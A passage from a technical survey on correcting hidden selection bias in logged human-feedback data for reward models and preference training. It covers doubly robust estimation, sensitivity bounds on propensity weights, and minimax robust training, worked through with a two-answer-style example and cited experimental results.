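| Preference model | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Response probabilities | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.51 | 0.21 |

Having one correct component clearly helped, but it did not eliminate the error. With a random preference model, the mean squared error hardly changed between 2,000 and 3,000 pairs, although in theory it should keep falling towards zero. This is probably because Xu and colleagues capped the weights at 100 in that test. A capped weight is no longer correct, so neither component was fully correct.

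They also built a training method, *doubly robust preference optimisation* (DRPO), on the estimator. It adjusts the language model to maximise $\hat p_{\text{DR}}$, with a penalty for moving away from the old model. The preference model provides most of the training signal. When a person's choice differs from its prediction, the correction term makes the chosen response more likely and the other less likely, in proportion to their weights.

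DRPO has better theoretical guarantees than its two main alternatives. The error bound for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, grows with the error in the reward model. DPO's bound grows with the error in the old model's probabilities, and DRPO's grows with the product of the two errors. These are upper bounds, and they assume that no importance weight exceeds some constant. In the proof, the bias bound also grows in proportion to that constant, which is large for long responses.

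Xu and colleagues tested DRPO on summarising Reddit posts because the available old model came from a filtered part of the data, so its probabilities were wrong. With a one-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, DRPO's win rates against seven variants of DPO ranged from 57.5% (against ORPO) to 98.5%. On a dialogue task, DRPO beat PPO 57% of the time using the same preference model and roughly tied with DPO. It did best on that task with a more flexible preference model that drops the Bradley–Terry assumption.

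These results support the whole training recipe more than double robustness itself. Xu and colleagues restricted the weights to [0.04, 2.5] during training, a range they describe as a fairly casual choice. A weight capped at 2.5 cannot correct for a response that has become 25 times as likely, so the method relies mostly on the preference model. Unlike standard DPO, the method also draws fresh responses from the new model during training, which may account for part of its lead.

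Lin and colleagues use double robustness where its guarantee is strongest. They take the weights from a crowdsourced dataset in which readers got texts at random, so the weights are correct by design. They can then train the model of readers' responses on a much larger dataset with hidden confounding, because the weights correct any resulting bias.

A typical feedback log has no randomised part. If users' histories are missing and the developer reconstructs the response probabilities afterwards, both components rely on the same incomplete columns and can be wrong for the same reason. The developer then has to decide how far the estimated probabilities might be from the true ones.

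## Choosing the set of plausible propensities

An estimated propensity can be wrong because the log is too small to determine it precisely, or because the log omits a variable that influenced selection. A larger log reduces the first kind of error but not the second. For either kind, a developer can replace the single estimate with an *uncertainty set*, the collection of propensities they consider plausible, and find the worst result within it. The set has to include the true propensities without being so wide that the worst result is uninformative.

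### Propensities that fit the log almost equally well

Tanimoto builds a set from the log itself. Let $\mu$ be a model of the propensities, and let $\hat E(\mu)$ be its average prediction error on the log, such as the average of $-\log$ of the probability it gave to each logged choice. The set is

$$\mathcal U=\{\mu\in M_0:\ \hat E(\mu)\le c\},$$

where $M_0$ is a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, and $c$ is the tolerance. Tanimoto suggests setting $c$ to the error of a propensity model whose training stopped early to avoid overfitting. Every model that fits at least as well as that one then counts as plausible.

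In the example with two answer styles, the old model gave detailed answers to 50 of 500 easy prompts, so the best estimate of its propensity to do so is 0.1. A common statistical cutoff keeps every value whose total log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, here 0.076 to 0.128. The weight on these answers then lies between 7.8 and 13.2. If the other propensities are right, the normalised approval rate for detailed answers lies between 0.631 and 0.671.

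With 50,000 easy prompts, the same cutoff gives a range of 0.097 to 0.103. But the tolerance, measured as average error above the minimum, has to shrink as the log grows. It is 0.0038 for 500 prompts and a hundredth of that for 50,000. If a developer always kept $c$ at 0.0038 above the minimum, the range would remain 0.076 to 0.128 however much data arrived.

Tanimoto assumes no hidden confounding, so every model in this set predicts selection from recorded variables only. Approved and disapproved answers of the same kind therefore always get the same weight. If the difficulty column is missing, the set narrows around 0.45 as the log grows, and the developer becomes more certain of that value even though the true propensities are 0.1 and 0.8.

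### Limiting the influence of hidden causes

Statisticians usually handle missing variables with the *marginal sensitivity model*, which Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, credit to a 2006 paper by Tan. It limits how much hidden causes can change the odds of selection, where the odds are the probability of selection divided by the probability of non-selection. With nominal propensity $\tilde e$, true propensity $e$ and sensitivity parameter $\Gamma\ge 1$, it assumes

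$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\le\frac{e/(1-e)}{\tilde e/(1-\tilde e)}\le\Gamma .$$

Setting $\Gamma=1$ rules out hidden confounding, and $\Gamma=2$ lets hidden causes double or halve the odds.

The limits on the weights follow directly. Write $\tilde W=1/\tilde e$ for the nominal weight and $W=1/e$ for the true one. The odds are then $1/(\tilde W-1)$ and $1/(W-1)$, so the ratio in the middle equals $(\tilde W-1)/(W-1)$. Rearranging gives the limits that Kallus and Zhou use:

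$$1+\frac{\tilde W-1}{\Gamma}\ \le\ W\ \le\ 1+\Gamma(\tilde W-1).$$

With $\Gamma=2$, the four kinds of record in the example have these limits.

| Prompt | Answer | Nominal propensity | Nominal weight | Lowest weight | Highest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Detailed | 0.1 | 10 | 5.5 | 19 |
| Easy | Brief | 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| Hard | Detailed | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| Hard | Brief | 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

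The range is wide for answers the old model rarely gave and narrow for those it nearly always gave, because the log already contains almost all the ratings for these common answers. A $\Gamma$ of 2 is reasonable, since the forgotten filter described earlier moved the correct weight on detailed answers to easy prompts from 10 to 19, the upper limit in the table.

These limits don't depend on the number of records, so a log of ten million ratings leaves the same range as a log of a thousand. The weights can also depend on the rating, so approved and disapproved answers in the same row can have different weights. This lets the model represent hidden confounding, which no propensity model based on recorded variables can do.

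Zhao and colleagues point out that $\Gamma$ is harder to choose when the nominal propensity comes from a fitted formula, such as a logistic regression, because $\Gamma$ then has to cover the formula's errors as well as hidden causes. A developer who reconstructs the old model's probabilities from a substitute model has the same difficulty.

### What happens to the two answer styles

The lowest approval rate for detailed answers at $\Gamma=2$ comes from giving every approved answer its lowest weight and every disapproved answer its highest:

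$$\frac{5.5\times40+1.125\times200}{5.5\times40+1.125\times200+19\times10+1.5\times200}=\frac{445}{935}=0.476 .$$

Swapping the high and low weights gives the highest rate, 0.791. The same calculation gives a range of 0.430 to 0.748 for brief answers. Zhao and colleagues prove that the extremes always have this form. For ratings on a scale, every record above some cutoff gets one weight limit and every record below it gets the other, so a computer can find the interval almost as fast as it can sort the ratings.

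However, some of these weights are impossible. The 50 detailed answers to easy prompts represent all 500 easy prompts, so their true weights must add up to 500. In the calculation above they add up to 410, while the weights on detailed answers to hard prompts add up to 525.

Requiring the weights to average correctly within each prompt type rules this out. For easy prompts, the ten disapproved answers can still have a weight of 19 each, or 190 in total. That leaves 310 for the forty approved ones, or 7.75 each instead of 5.5. For hard prompts, the approved answers keep their lowest weight of 1.125, for a total of 225, and the disapproved ones get 1.375 each. The lowest possible rate is then $(310+225)/1000=0.535$.

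| Assumption | Detailed answers | Brief answers |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounding | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| $\Gamma=2$, weight limits only | 0.476 to 0.791 | 0.430 to 0.748 |
| $\Gamma=2$, weights average correctly | 0.535 to 0.720 | 0.535 to 0.723 |
| Any $\Gamma$, weights average correctly | 0.24 to 0.79 | 0.435 to 0.885 |

The last row covers every possibility for the answers the old model didn't give, from people disapproving of all of them to people approving of all of them. Detailed answers cannot score above 0.79 under any assumption, but the weight limits alone allow 0.791 at $\Gamma=2$.

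At $\Gamma=2$ the log is not enough to rank the two styles. A developer can instead ask how large $\Gamma$ has to be before the ranking is in doubt. Zhao and colleagues trace this kind of question to a 1959 study of smoking and lung cancer by Cornfield and others. They calculated that a hidden predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers to explain the link, which made that explanation hard to believe.

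The ranking of the two styles is much easier to overturn. With the weight limits alone, the lowest rate for detailed answers meets the highest rate for brief ones at a $\Gamma$ of about 1.11. If the weights must also average correctly, they meet at about 1.195. At that value, the true probability of a detailed answer to an easy prompt is between 0.085 and 0.117, so a small hidden influence can make the ranking uncertain, and sampling error adds to that uncertainty.

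The case for answering easy prompts briefly and hard ones in detail is stronger. At $\Gamma=2$, with weights that average correctly, this policy's approval rate is between 0.67 and 0.73. The old model's rate of 0.675 comes from the log and doesn't depend on $\Gamma$. Apart from sampling error, the new policy is sure to beat the old model for $\Gamma$ up to about 1.74. The old model already did most of what the new policy does, so the new policy's value depends less on ratings that nobody gave.

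### Sharp bounds

Statisticians call an interval *sharp* if it is the narrowest one that the data and the assumptions allow. A developer who used only the weight limits would think the ranking holds only up to 1.11, when it holds up to 1.195. In the example, making the interval sharp took one extra requirement for each prompt type. Real logs contain many variables, some continuous, and the weights have to average correctly at every combination of their values.

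*Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) reduces this infinite list of requirements to one. The average rating is highest when $\tilde W-1$ is multiplied by $\Gamma$ for high ratings and divided by $\Gamma$ for low ones. These factors must average 1 at each value of the recorded variables, so a share $1/(\Gamma+1)$ of the ratings must count as high. With $\Gamma=2$, for example, $\tilde W-1$ is doubled for the top third of ratings and halved for the rest, and $\tfrac13\times2+\tfrac23\times\tfrac12=1$. The cutoff between high and low is therefore the $\Gamma/(\Gamma+1)$ quantile of the ratings, given the recorded variables. It is enough to estimate this quantile and require the weights to reproduce its average.

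Their example shows how much the averaging requirement can narrow the interval. A recorded variable follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a fair coin decides treatment, and the outcome equals the variable plus standard normal noise. At $\Gamma=2$ the sharp interval for the average treated outcome is $\pm0.27$ for every $\sigma$. The interval from the weight limits alone is at least $\pm0.27\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}$ in large samples, or about $\pm0.85$ when $\sigma=3$. The better the recorded variables predict the outcome, the more ignoring the averaging requirement widens a developer's interval. If the quantile estimate is wrong, the interval is too wide in large samples, which is safer than being too narrow.

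Dorn and Guo's guarantees assume continuous outcomes, whereas a thumbs-up or a choice between two responses has only two values. Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, give a formula for this case. If people approve of a share $m$ of the logged answers of some kind, the approval rate that the same kind of answer would have earned on the remaining prompts lies between

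$$\max\Big\{1-\Gamma(1-m),\ \frac{m}{\Gamma}\Big\}\quad\text{and}\quad \min\Big\{1-\frac{1-m}{\Gamma},\ \Gamma m\Big\}.$$

For detailed answers to easy prompts, $m=0.8$, so at $\Gamma=2$ the unseen rate is between 0.6 and 0.9. The old model gave such answers 10% of the time, so the overall rate is between $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.6=0.62$ and $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.9=0.89$.

The estimators that Dorn and colleagues build on this formula need a model of the ratings and a model of the nominal propensities. If either model is accurate, the bounds remain valid in large samples, although they may be too wide. If $\Gamma$ is too small, the bounds can be invalid even when both models are accurate.

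### Deciding how large Γ should be

The analyst cannot determine $\Gamma$ from the log. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice to decision-makers, based on their prior beliefs about hidden confounding. To inform those beliefs, Kallus and Zhou describe leaving out each recorded variable in turn, re-estimating the propensities and checking how much the odds change. A subject expert then judges whether a hidden cause could plausibly change the odds as much.

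In the data on hormone replacement therapy, leaving out a variable typically changed the odds of treatment by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2, except for strong predictors such as age. Kallus and Zhou then chose treatment rules at several values of $\Gamma$ and calculated how each would do if the true value were different. A rule chosen at $\Gamma=1.05$ could do substantially worse than treating nobody if the true value was between 1.1 and 1.2. A rule chosen at $\Gamma=1.14$ remained safe up to about 1.2 and lost little benefit if confounding was weaker.

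The same exercise in the two-style example gives a much larger number. Without the difficulty column, the nominal odds of a detailed answer are 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The true odds are 0.11 for easy prompts and 4 for hard ones, so difficulty changes the odds by factors of 7.4 and 4.9. But the sharp intervals already contain both true approval rates, 0.65 and 0.60, at a $\Gamma$ of about 3. A benchmark based on selection alone can therefore be too cautious when a variable such as difficulty strongly affects selection but only loosely predicts ratings.

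An estimate of the influence of unrecorded variables, made by leaving out recorded ones in turn, can be too low. If a log records only language and prompt length, leaving out each one gives little indication of how strongly a user's conversation history influenced the old model. The estimate can also be too low when recorded variables overlap, because leaving one out changes little if another carries the same information.

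A single $\Gamma$ also assumes that hidden causes could push every record to its limit. Kallus and Zhou suggest a *budgeted* set for cases where confounding probably affects only some records, such as patients with an unusual risk factor. It keeps the limits on each weight and adds a cap on the average change:

$$\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,A_i=a}|W_i-\tilde W_i|\le \rho\,D_a,$$

where $n_a$ is the number of records with answer type $a$, $D_a$ is the average of the largest changes that the limits allow, and $\rho$ is a fraction below 1. For detailed answers at $\Gamma=2$, $D_a$ is 1.22. With $\rho=0.25$ and no averaging requirement, the interval narrows from between 0.476 and 0.791 to between 0.571 and 0.719. The developer now has two numbers to defend, but the second may be easier to judge, for example if only a known minority of users had custom instructions that the log omits.

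### Choosing where to apply the limit

For a language model, $\Gamma$ could in principle apply to every token. If a developer allows each token's probability to be off by a factor of 1.05, the error compounds over 200 tokens to $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, so the weight of a response could be 17,000 times too large or too small. Over 50 tokens it compounds to only 11. Long answers would therefore get a much wider range than short ones, although length does not make hidden causes stronger. Keeping a 200-token response within a factor of 2 would require a limit of 1.0035 per token, which is tighter than the 1% errors considered earlier. The worst case also assumes that every token's error goes in the same direction.

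Applying $\Gamma$ to the whole response removes the dependence on length. Any particular long text has a tiny probability, so the weight limits are almost exactly $\tilde W/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma\tilde W$. But few people could judge whether a user's history might have doubled the chance of one exact text. Most texts also appear only once, so their weights can't be checked against a known total for a group of identical responses.

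It makes more sense to limit the probability of a *kind* of record. If the missing variable is conversation history that made the old model write longer answers, the limit should apply to the probability of a detailed answer to a given type of prompt. If the log overrepresents some topics for unknown reasons, the limit should apply to the ratio between each topic's share of the target and its share of the log. In both cases the developer can estimate the nominal value by counting and ask product staff whether doubling the odds is plausible.

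The limit can also apply to who judges the answers. Suppose 80% of experts approve of answers full of jargon, compared with 40% of other people, and the developer estimates that 30% of the target users are experts. The expected approval rate is 52%. If the odds that a user is an expert could be anywhere from half to double the estimate, the share of experts is between 18% and 46%, and the approval rate is between 47% and 58%.

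When users pick their own model, Jin and Syrgkanis assume that a user's hidden state affects the choice of model and the rating, but not the text once the prompt and the model are fixed. They consider this natural for stateless systems, whose output depends only on the input and internal randomness. Under this assumption, the limit belongs on the probability of the user's choice of model, which is a single number for each conversation. The assumption fails for a model that remembers earlier conversations if the log omits that memory.

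Grouping treats all answers within a group as interchangeable. If the new model's detailed answers are more accurate than the old model's, changing the weight on detailed answers won't capture the improvement. Finer groups reduce this problem but leave fewer records in each.

### Robust preference methods that guard against other errors

Several methods for preference training also optimise for the worst case in a set, but their sets cover kinds of error other than uncertainty in the propensities.

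In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) try to keep a model working when prompts differ from those in the training data. Their set contains every distribution within a *total variation distance* $\rho$ of the preference data. This distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They trained models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. The robust version improved reward-model accuracy on average, and markedly on reasoning tasks.

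This set is centred on the raw log, so it doesn't use what the developer knows about selection. In the two-style example, a policy of always answering in detail is a distance of 0.55 from the log. A set large enough to include that policy also contains distributions with more than half their weight on a handful of records. When the propensities are right, inverse propensity weights correct for the difference between the log and the policy without an uncertainty set. With these weights, $\Gamma$ only has to cover the remaining doubt about the propensities.

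Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, criticise sets over the whole data distribution because the worst case can put weight on very unlikely prompts and responses. Their method, DPO-PRO, treats the prompts and responses as reliable and varies only the preference probability. If $q$ is the estimated chance that people prefer one response to another, the plausible values $p$ satisfy

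$$(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q).$$

With $q=0.6$ and $\rho=0.1$, for example, $p$ can be anywhere from 0.445 to 0.755. The method penalises the language model for strong preferences where people's choices are nearly even. With only one yes-or-no label per pair, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the method reduces to ordinary DPO, unless the developer first softens the labels.

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO by mixing flipped preferences into the training data. With no flips, an AI judge preferred DPO's responses to the dataset's preferred responses in 43.8% of comparisons, and those of the best version of DPO-PRO in 43.2%. With 60% flipped, the win rates were 27.0% for DPO and 29.0% for DPO-PRO. But flipping 60% of preferences reverses the majority view, so a method that simply learns less from the labels should do better. In a separate task, designing reward functions for a public health programme, the win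 rates without flips were 55.0% for DPO and 35.3% for DPO-PRO. With 30% flipped, they were 45.0% and 63.9%.

A set of preference probabilities could account for some hidden confounding, because confounding also makes the logged rates wrong. But it would fit poorly because its width doesn't depend on how often the old model gave each answer. At $\Gamma=2$, the approval rate for detailed answers to easy prompts could be as low as 0.62, compared with 0.8 in the log. Including 0.62 in the set requires $\rho$ of about 0.2. The same $\rho$ would allow any rate between 0.765 and 1 for brief answers to easy prompts, although the sharp interval is only 0.89 to 0.905.

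The third kind of error is in the reward model's scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) considers every set of rewards for a prompt's possible responses whose total distance from the reward model's scores is at most $\delta$. It minimises the worst-case *regret*, the gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy under the same rewards. On a "gold" reward model held out from training, this method peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO, 1.27 for GRPO (another common reinforcement learning algorithm) and 0.79 for optimising the worst-case reward.

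This set may offer some protection against hidden confounding, which is one of many reasons a reward can be wrong. But $\delta$ does not describe how the feedback was selected. Wang and colleagues adjust it according to how far the language model has drifted from its starting point, which is at best a rough guide to overlap. A developer who knows that one kind of answer appeared in 90% of cases and another in 10% can use those rates in the weight limits to determine how much to doubt each rating.

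## Training against the worst case in the set

An uncertainty set gives a range for each approval rate, but a developer has to train a single reward model. *Minimax* training alternates between two steps. The first finds the propensities in the set that make the current model's weighted loss largest, and the second adjusts the model to reduce that loss. Training stops when the propensities and the model no longer change much.

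With the estimated propensities, a reward model that can score only style predicts an approval rate of 0.65 for detailed answers. The statistical cutoff described earlier allows the old model's probability of giving a detailed answer to an easy prompt to range from 0.076 to 0.128. At a prediction of 0.65, the loss is lower on easy prompts, where people approve of 80% of detailed answers, than on hard ones, where they approve of 50%. The average loss is therefore largest when easy prompts count least, which happens at a propensity of 0.128. The model lowers its prediction to the approval rate under that weighting, 0.631. The worst propensity is still 0.128 at the new prediction, so training stops.

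If the developer instead chose both the model and the propensities to minimise the loss, the result would move the other way. The loss is lowest at a propensity of 0.076, which gives easy prompts more weight and leads to a prediction of 0.671. With no limit on the propensities, nearly all the weight would go to easy prompts and the prediction would approach 0.80. Joint minimisation fails because lowering the weight of hard records always reduces the loss, whether or not the new weights are more accurate.

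### When the propensities are only estimates

Tanimoto justifies minimax training by splitting a predictor's true loss into three parts. Let $L(\theta;\mu)$ be the expected loss of predictor $\theta$ when propensity model $\mu$ supplies the weights, and let $\hat L(\theta;\mu)$ be the same loss measured on the log. The true propensities are $\mu^0$, the set of candidate propensity models is $M$, and the best approximation to the truth in that set is $\mu^*$. Then

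$$L(\theta;\mu^0)=\underbrace{L(\theta;\mu^0)-L(\theta;\mu^*)}_{\text{misspecification}}+\underbrace{L(\theta;\mu^*)-\max_{\mu\in M}\hat L(\theta;\mu)}_{\text{optimistic error}}+\underbrace{\max_{\mu\in M}\hat L(\theta;\mu)}_{\text{worst-case loss}}.$$

Misspecification is zero if $M$ contains the true propensities. The worst-case loss is the only part a developer can calculate, and training minimises it. The optimistic error is the amount by which the worst-case loss could still be too low. Since $\mu^*$ is in $M$, the worst-case loss is at least $\hat L(\theta;\mu^*)$, so the optimistic error is at most $L(\theta;\mu^*)-\hat L(\theta;\mu^*)$. This bound is the ordinary gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data, with the weights held fixed. A few very large weights widen the gap, so Tanimoto also limits the average squared weight.

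If $M$ is too large, the predictor sacrifices accuracy to guard against propensities that are wrong.

Tanimoto applied the method to predicting how much a treatment would change each person's outcome. The robust version, NuDRNet, builds on DRNet, a doubly robust network. DRNet combines outcome models and propensity weights into a rough estimate of the effect for each record, then trains another network to predict those estimates.

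1. Fit the outcome models and an initial propensity model in the usual way.
2. On each batch of records, adjust the effect network to reduce the loss and adjust the propensity model to increase it.
3. Penalise the propensity model whenever it predicts the logged treatments less well than the initial one did.
4. After each pass through the data, raise the penalty in proportion to any remaining violation, and raise it faster if the violation is not shrinking.
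5. Stop when the error on held-out records, calculated with the initial propensities, no longer improves.

The penalty has to grow because a fixed one doesn't reliably keep the propensity model inside the set.

The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted effects on simulated data with additive noise, averaged over ten runs. The last column is for a DRNet that used the true propensities.

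| Records | Standard DRNet | Robust version | True propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.91 | 4.02 | 4.15 |
| 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 20,000 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

With 20,000 records, the robust version did almost as well as the network that used the true propensities. With 2,000 records, neither the robust version nor the true propensities helped, so most of the error at that size must have come from something other than inaccurate propensities. When the noise grew with the outcome, clear gains again began at 10,000 records, where the error fell from 3.20 to 2.44.

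The source of these gains is uncertain. Every setting that Tanimoto tried also penalised large squared weights, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training against the worst case from the benefit of more even weights. Results on real data were mixed. On Jobs, a dataset about a job-training programme with a randomised test set, the robust version reduced DRNet's error from 9.10 to 8.62 but raised the error of another network, SNet, from 9.36 to 9.51. Training also diverged in some runs, so Tanimoto recommends keeping the best parameters found so far.

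The evidence against joint minimisation is much clearer. Tanimoto tested an earlier method that learns the weights and the outcome predictions together. Its error rose from 61.47 with 500 records to 74.67 with 20,000. A version of the same network without reweighting had an error of 0.62 with 20,000 records. Tanimoto notes that the method also tends to produce extreme weights, so a preference for easy records may not be the only cause of the error.

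### Averaging over plausible propensities

A developer can also average over the plausible propensities. Zhang (2025), in *Causal Inference as Distribution Adaptation*, resamples the records 1,000 times, fits a propensity model to each sample, and trains the outcome models to do well on average across all 1,000. Because the goal is to estimate a treatment's average effect, which is a difference between two average outcomes, the training loss is the squared difference between the error for treated people and the error for untreated people. Errors that shift both predictions equally cancel.

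In simulations with 100 to 1,000 records, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 14.88% compared with a standard doubly robust method when the outcome model was too simple, but increased it by up to 2.64% when the outcome model was correct. These simulations had no hidden confounding, and the propensity model always had the right form. Resampling captures only the uncertainty from limited data, so it cannot make up for a missing difficulty column.

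Averaging would also do little for an ordinary weighted reward-model loss. That loss is the sum of each record's loss times its weight, so averaging it over 1,000 sets of propensities is the same as training once with each record's average weight. In the two-style example, the average weight on detailed answers to easy prompts would be about 10.2 instead of 10, and the predicted approval rate would still round to 0.65. Zhang's loss squares a weighted sum, so it also depends on how much the weights vary.

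A reward model also has to get the difference in reward right for each pair of responses. Errors that cancel out across the population can still make it wrong about individual prompts.

### A worst-case loss for preference pairs

Hidden causes can make a pair's weight depend on which response the person chose, so the worst case has to vary the weights pair by pair. Applying the limits from the marginal sensitivity model to the Bradley–Terry loss gives

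$$\min_r\ \max_{W}\ \frac{\sum_i W_i\,\ell_i(r)}{\sum_i W_i},\qquad \ell_i(r)=-\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,a_{w,i})-r(x_i,a_{l,i})\big),$$

where each weight $W_i$ stays within the same limits as before.

As with ratings, the worst case sets weights by a cutoff, which here is the worst-case average loss. Pairs with a loss above the cutoff get their highest weight and all other pairs get their lowest, because increasing a pair's weight raises the average only if the pair's loss is above that average.

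Suppose four pairs each have a nominal weight of 2. At $\Gamma=2$, each weight can be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.

| Loss | Probability the model gave to the person's choice | Nominal weight | Worst-case weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2.3 | 0.10 | 2 | 3 |

The average loss rises from 0.825 to

$$\frac{1.5\times(0.1+0.2+0.7)+3\times2.3}{3\times1.5+3}=\frac{8.4}{7.5}=1.12 .$$

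The last pair's share of the total weight rises from 25% to 40%. A pair's effect on the reward gap during training is proportional to its weight times one minus the probability in the second column. By that measure, the last pair's share rises from 54% to 70%.

This helps if the last pair represents a group that the log undersampled. For example, if experts wrote few of the prompts and disagree with most users about jargon, the reward model will make large errors on the experts' choices, and the extra weight will push it to learn their preferences. But if an annotator clicked the wrong button, the extra weight pushes the model towards the mistake. The loss is 2.3 in both cases, so a developer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as a second judgement of the pairs that get the highest weights.

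A single cutoff for the whole log can also shift weight to pairs the model can learn nothing more from. Suppose people split 95 to 5 on half of the pairs and evenly on the rest, and the reward model already predicts both rates correctly. If each weight can change by a factor of up to 2 but the average weight must stay the same, the worst case raises the evenly split pairs' share of the weight from 50% to 71%. No reward model can reduce the average loss on those pairs below 0.69, the loss from predicting 50%.

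Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, avoid this by letting the cutoff depend on the input. In their model, recorded variables can affect selection by any amount, but unrecorded ones can change the probability of selection by a factor of at most $\Gamma$. This is a limit on probabilities instead of odds, which makes little difference when selection is rare. The worst-case training loss for a record is then

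$$\frac{\ell}{\Gamma}+\Big(1-\frac1\Gamma\Big)\alpha(x)+\Big(\Gamma-\frac1\Gamma\Big)\max\{\ell-\alpha(x),\,0\},$$

where $\alpha(x)$ is the cutoff for input $x$. A second neural network learns the cutoff at the same time as the first learns to predict. For a reward model, the input would be the prompt and the two responses, without any indication of which one the person chose. The weights must average correctly for each input, so the worst case can't simply move weight from one kind of prompt to another.

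If the predictor is flexible enough, the best robust predictor doesn't depend on the target's mix of inputs, because training guards against the worst case at each input separately. With a simpler predictor, the developer also has to multiply the loss at each input by that input's frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the log, as in ordinary training.

### What robust training does to the rewards

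Suppose 80% of people in the log prefer $a_1$ to $a_0$. At $\Gamma=2$, the rate in the target population could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. A flexible robust reward model predicts 60%, because the rate in that range closest to 50% gives the smallest worst-case loss. The reward gap between the two responses shrinks from 1.39 to 0.41.

If between 25% and 75% of people in the log prefer $a_1$, the range at $\Gamma=2$ includes 50%, and the robust model gives both responses the same reward. These preferences then have no effect on the language model, even when they are real. Robust training also gives labelling errors more weight. If everyone prefers $a_1$ but annotators click the wrong response 5% of the time, it treats the error rate as 10%.

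The protection can also disappear when a large network fits its training data almost perfectly. Every loss is then close to zero, so reweighting the examples has almost no effect. To address this, Sahoo and colleagues hold out part of the data and keep the version of the model with the lowest worst-case loss on that part.

Sahoo and colleagues tested their method on a problem much like the one with voluntary feedback. The training data came from an online US health survey with a response rate of 2–10%, and the target was a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. The models predicted scores for anxiety and depression. As $\Gamma$ increased, error on the telephone survey fell and then rose, while error on the online survey kept rising. At every value of $\Gamma$, letting the cutoff vary with the input worked better than using a single cutoff. The telephone survey used different questions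 about mental health, so Sahoo and colleagues estimated its scores with a conversion formula. They could see which value of $\Gamma$ gave the lowest error because they had outcomes for the target population, which a developer choosing $\Gamma$ for a feedback log often lacks.

Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026) used a loss closer to Bradley–Terry in *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*. They used logistic models to predict who would have a bad outcome without help, so that agencies could give scarce housing or hospital beds to those most at risk. The hidden confounding comes from caseworkers, who often know things that aren't in the records.

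Edmonds and colleagues keep the odds limits in their worst case and add a version of the averaging requirement, so the reweighted records have to resemble the full population. Real datasets rarely contain exact matches for every combination of variables, so they allow a small difference between the two distributions, measured by how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. They also assume that caseworkers' extra knowledge led them, on average, to help people at greater risk. A developer who knows the direction of a bias could add a similar constraint, for example that people who chose a concise model like concise answers at least as much as other users do.

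Edmonds and colleagues added confounding of known strength to 15 public datasets. Strength is the coefficient on the hidden outcome in the log-odds of selection. The table gives the average calibration error, which measures how far predicted risks are from actual rates. The robust columns use the best value of $\Gamma$ among those tested.

| Strength of confounding | Inverse weighting | Doubly robust | Odds limits only | With extra constraints |
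|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.061 | 0.066 | 0.094 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 0.146 | 0.139 | 0.132 | 0.119 |
| 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.156 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.253 | 0.235 | 0.163 | 0.167 |

Robust training helped when confounding was present but worsened calibration when it was absent. The extra constraints reduced that harm and improved calibration at moderate strengths of confounding, but not at the highest. Even there, the model predicted only slightly better than assigning everyone a risk of one half, so it was not a good predictor despite its lower calibration error. The results also somewhat favour the method because the direction of the simulated confounding matched the assumption about caseworkers. Edmonds and colleagues found that a developer could drop this assumption where it didn't apply.

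Their exact solution would be hard to use on a large preference dataset because the number of constraints grows with the square of the number of records. They trained on only 1,500 records at a time. Sahoo and colleagues' approach is easier to scale because it needs only one additional network and ordinary gradient training.

None of these experiments used preference pairs. They support the idea that worst-case weights can help when selection depends on something unrecorded, but they do not show how often a high loss in a preference dataset comes from an undersampled group rather than a labelling error.

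### Measuring improvement against a baseline

A developer also has to decide whether the new language model is safe to deploy. Kallus and Zhou skip the reward model and choose a policy directly by how much worse it could be than a fixed baseline. Their *regret* is the baseline's value minus the new policy's value, so a negative number means an improvement. With $\pi_0$ now standing for the baseline, they solve

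$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{W}\ \big[\hat V(\pi_0;W)-\hat V(\pi;W)\big],\qquad \hat V(\pi;W)=\sum_a\frac{\sum_{i:A_i=a}W_i\,\pi(a\mid x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i:A_i=a}W_i},$$

where $A_i$ is the kind of answer in record $i$ and $y_i$ is its rating.

When policies are judged by their worst case, subtracting the baseline's value can change which one comes out best, because the same weights apply to the policy and the baseline, and the uncertainty cancels wherever the two would act in the same way. If the weights were known, the subtraction would not affect the choice.

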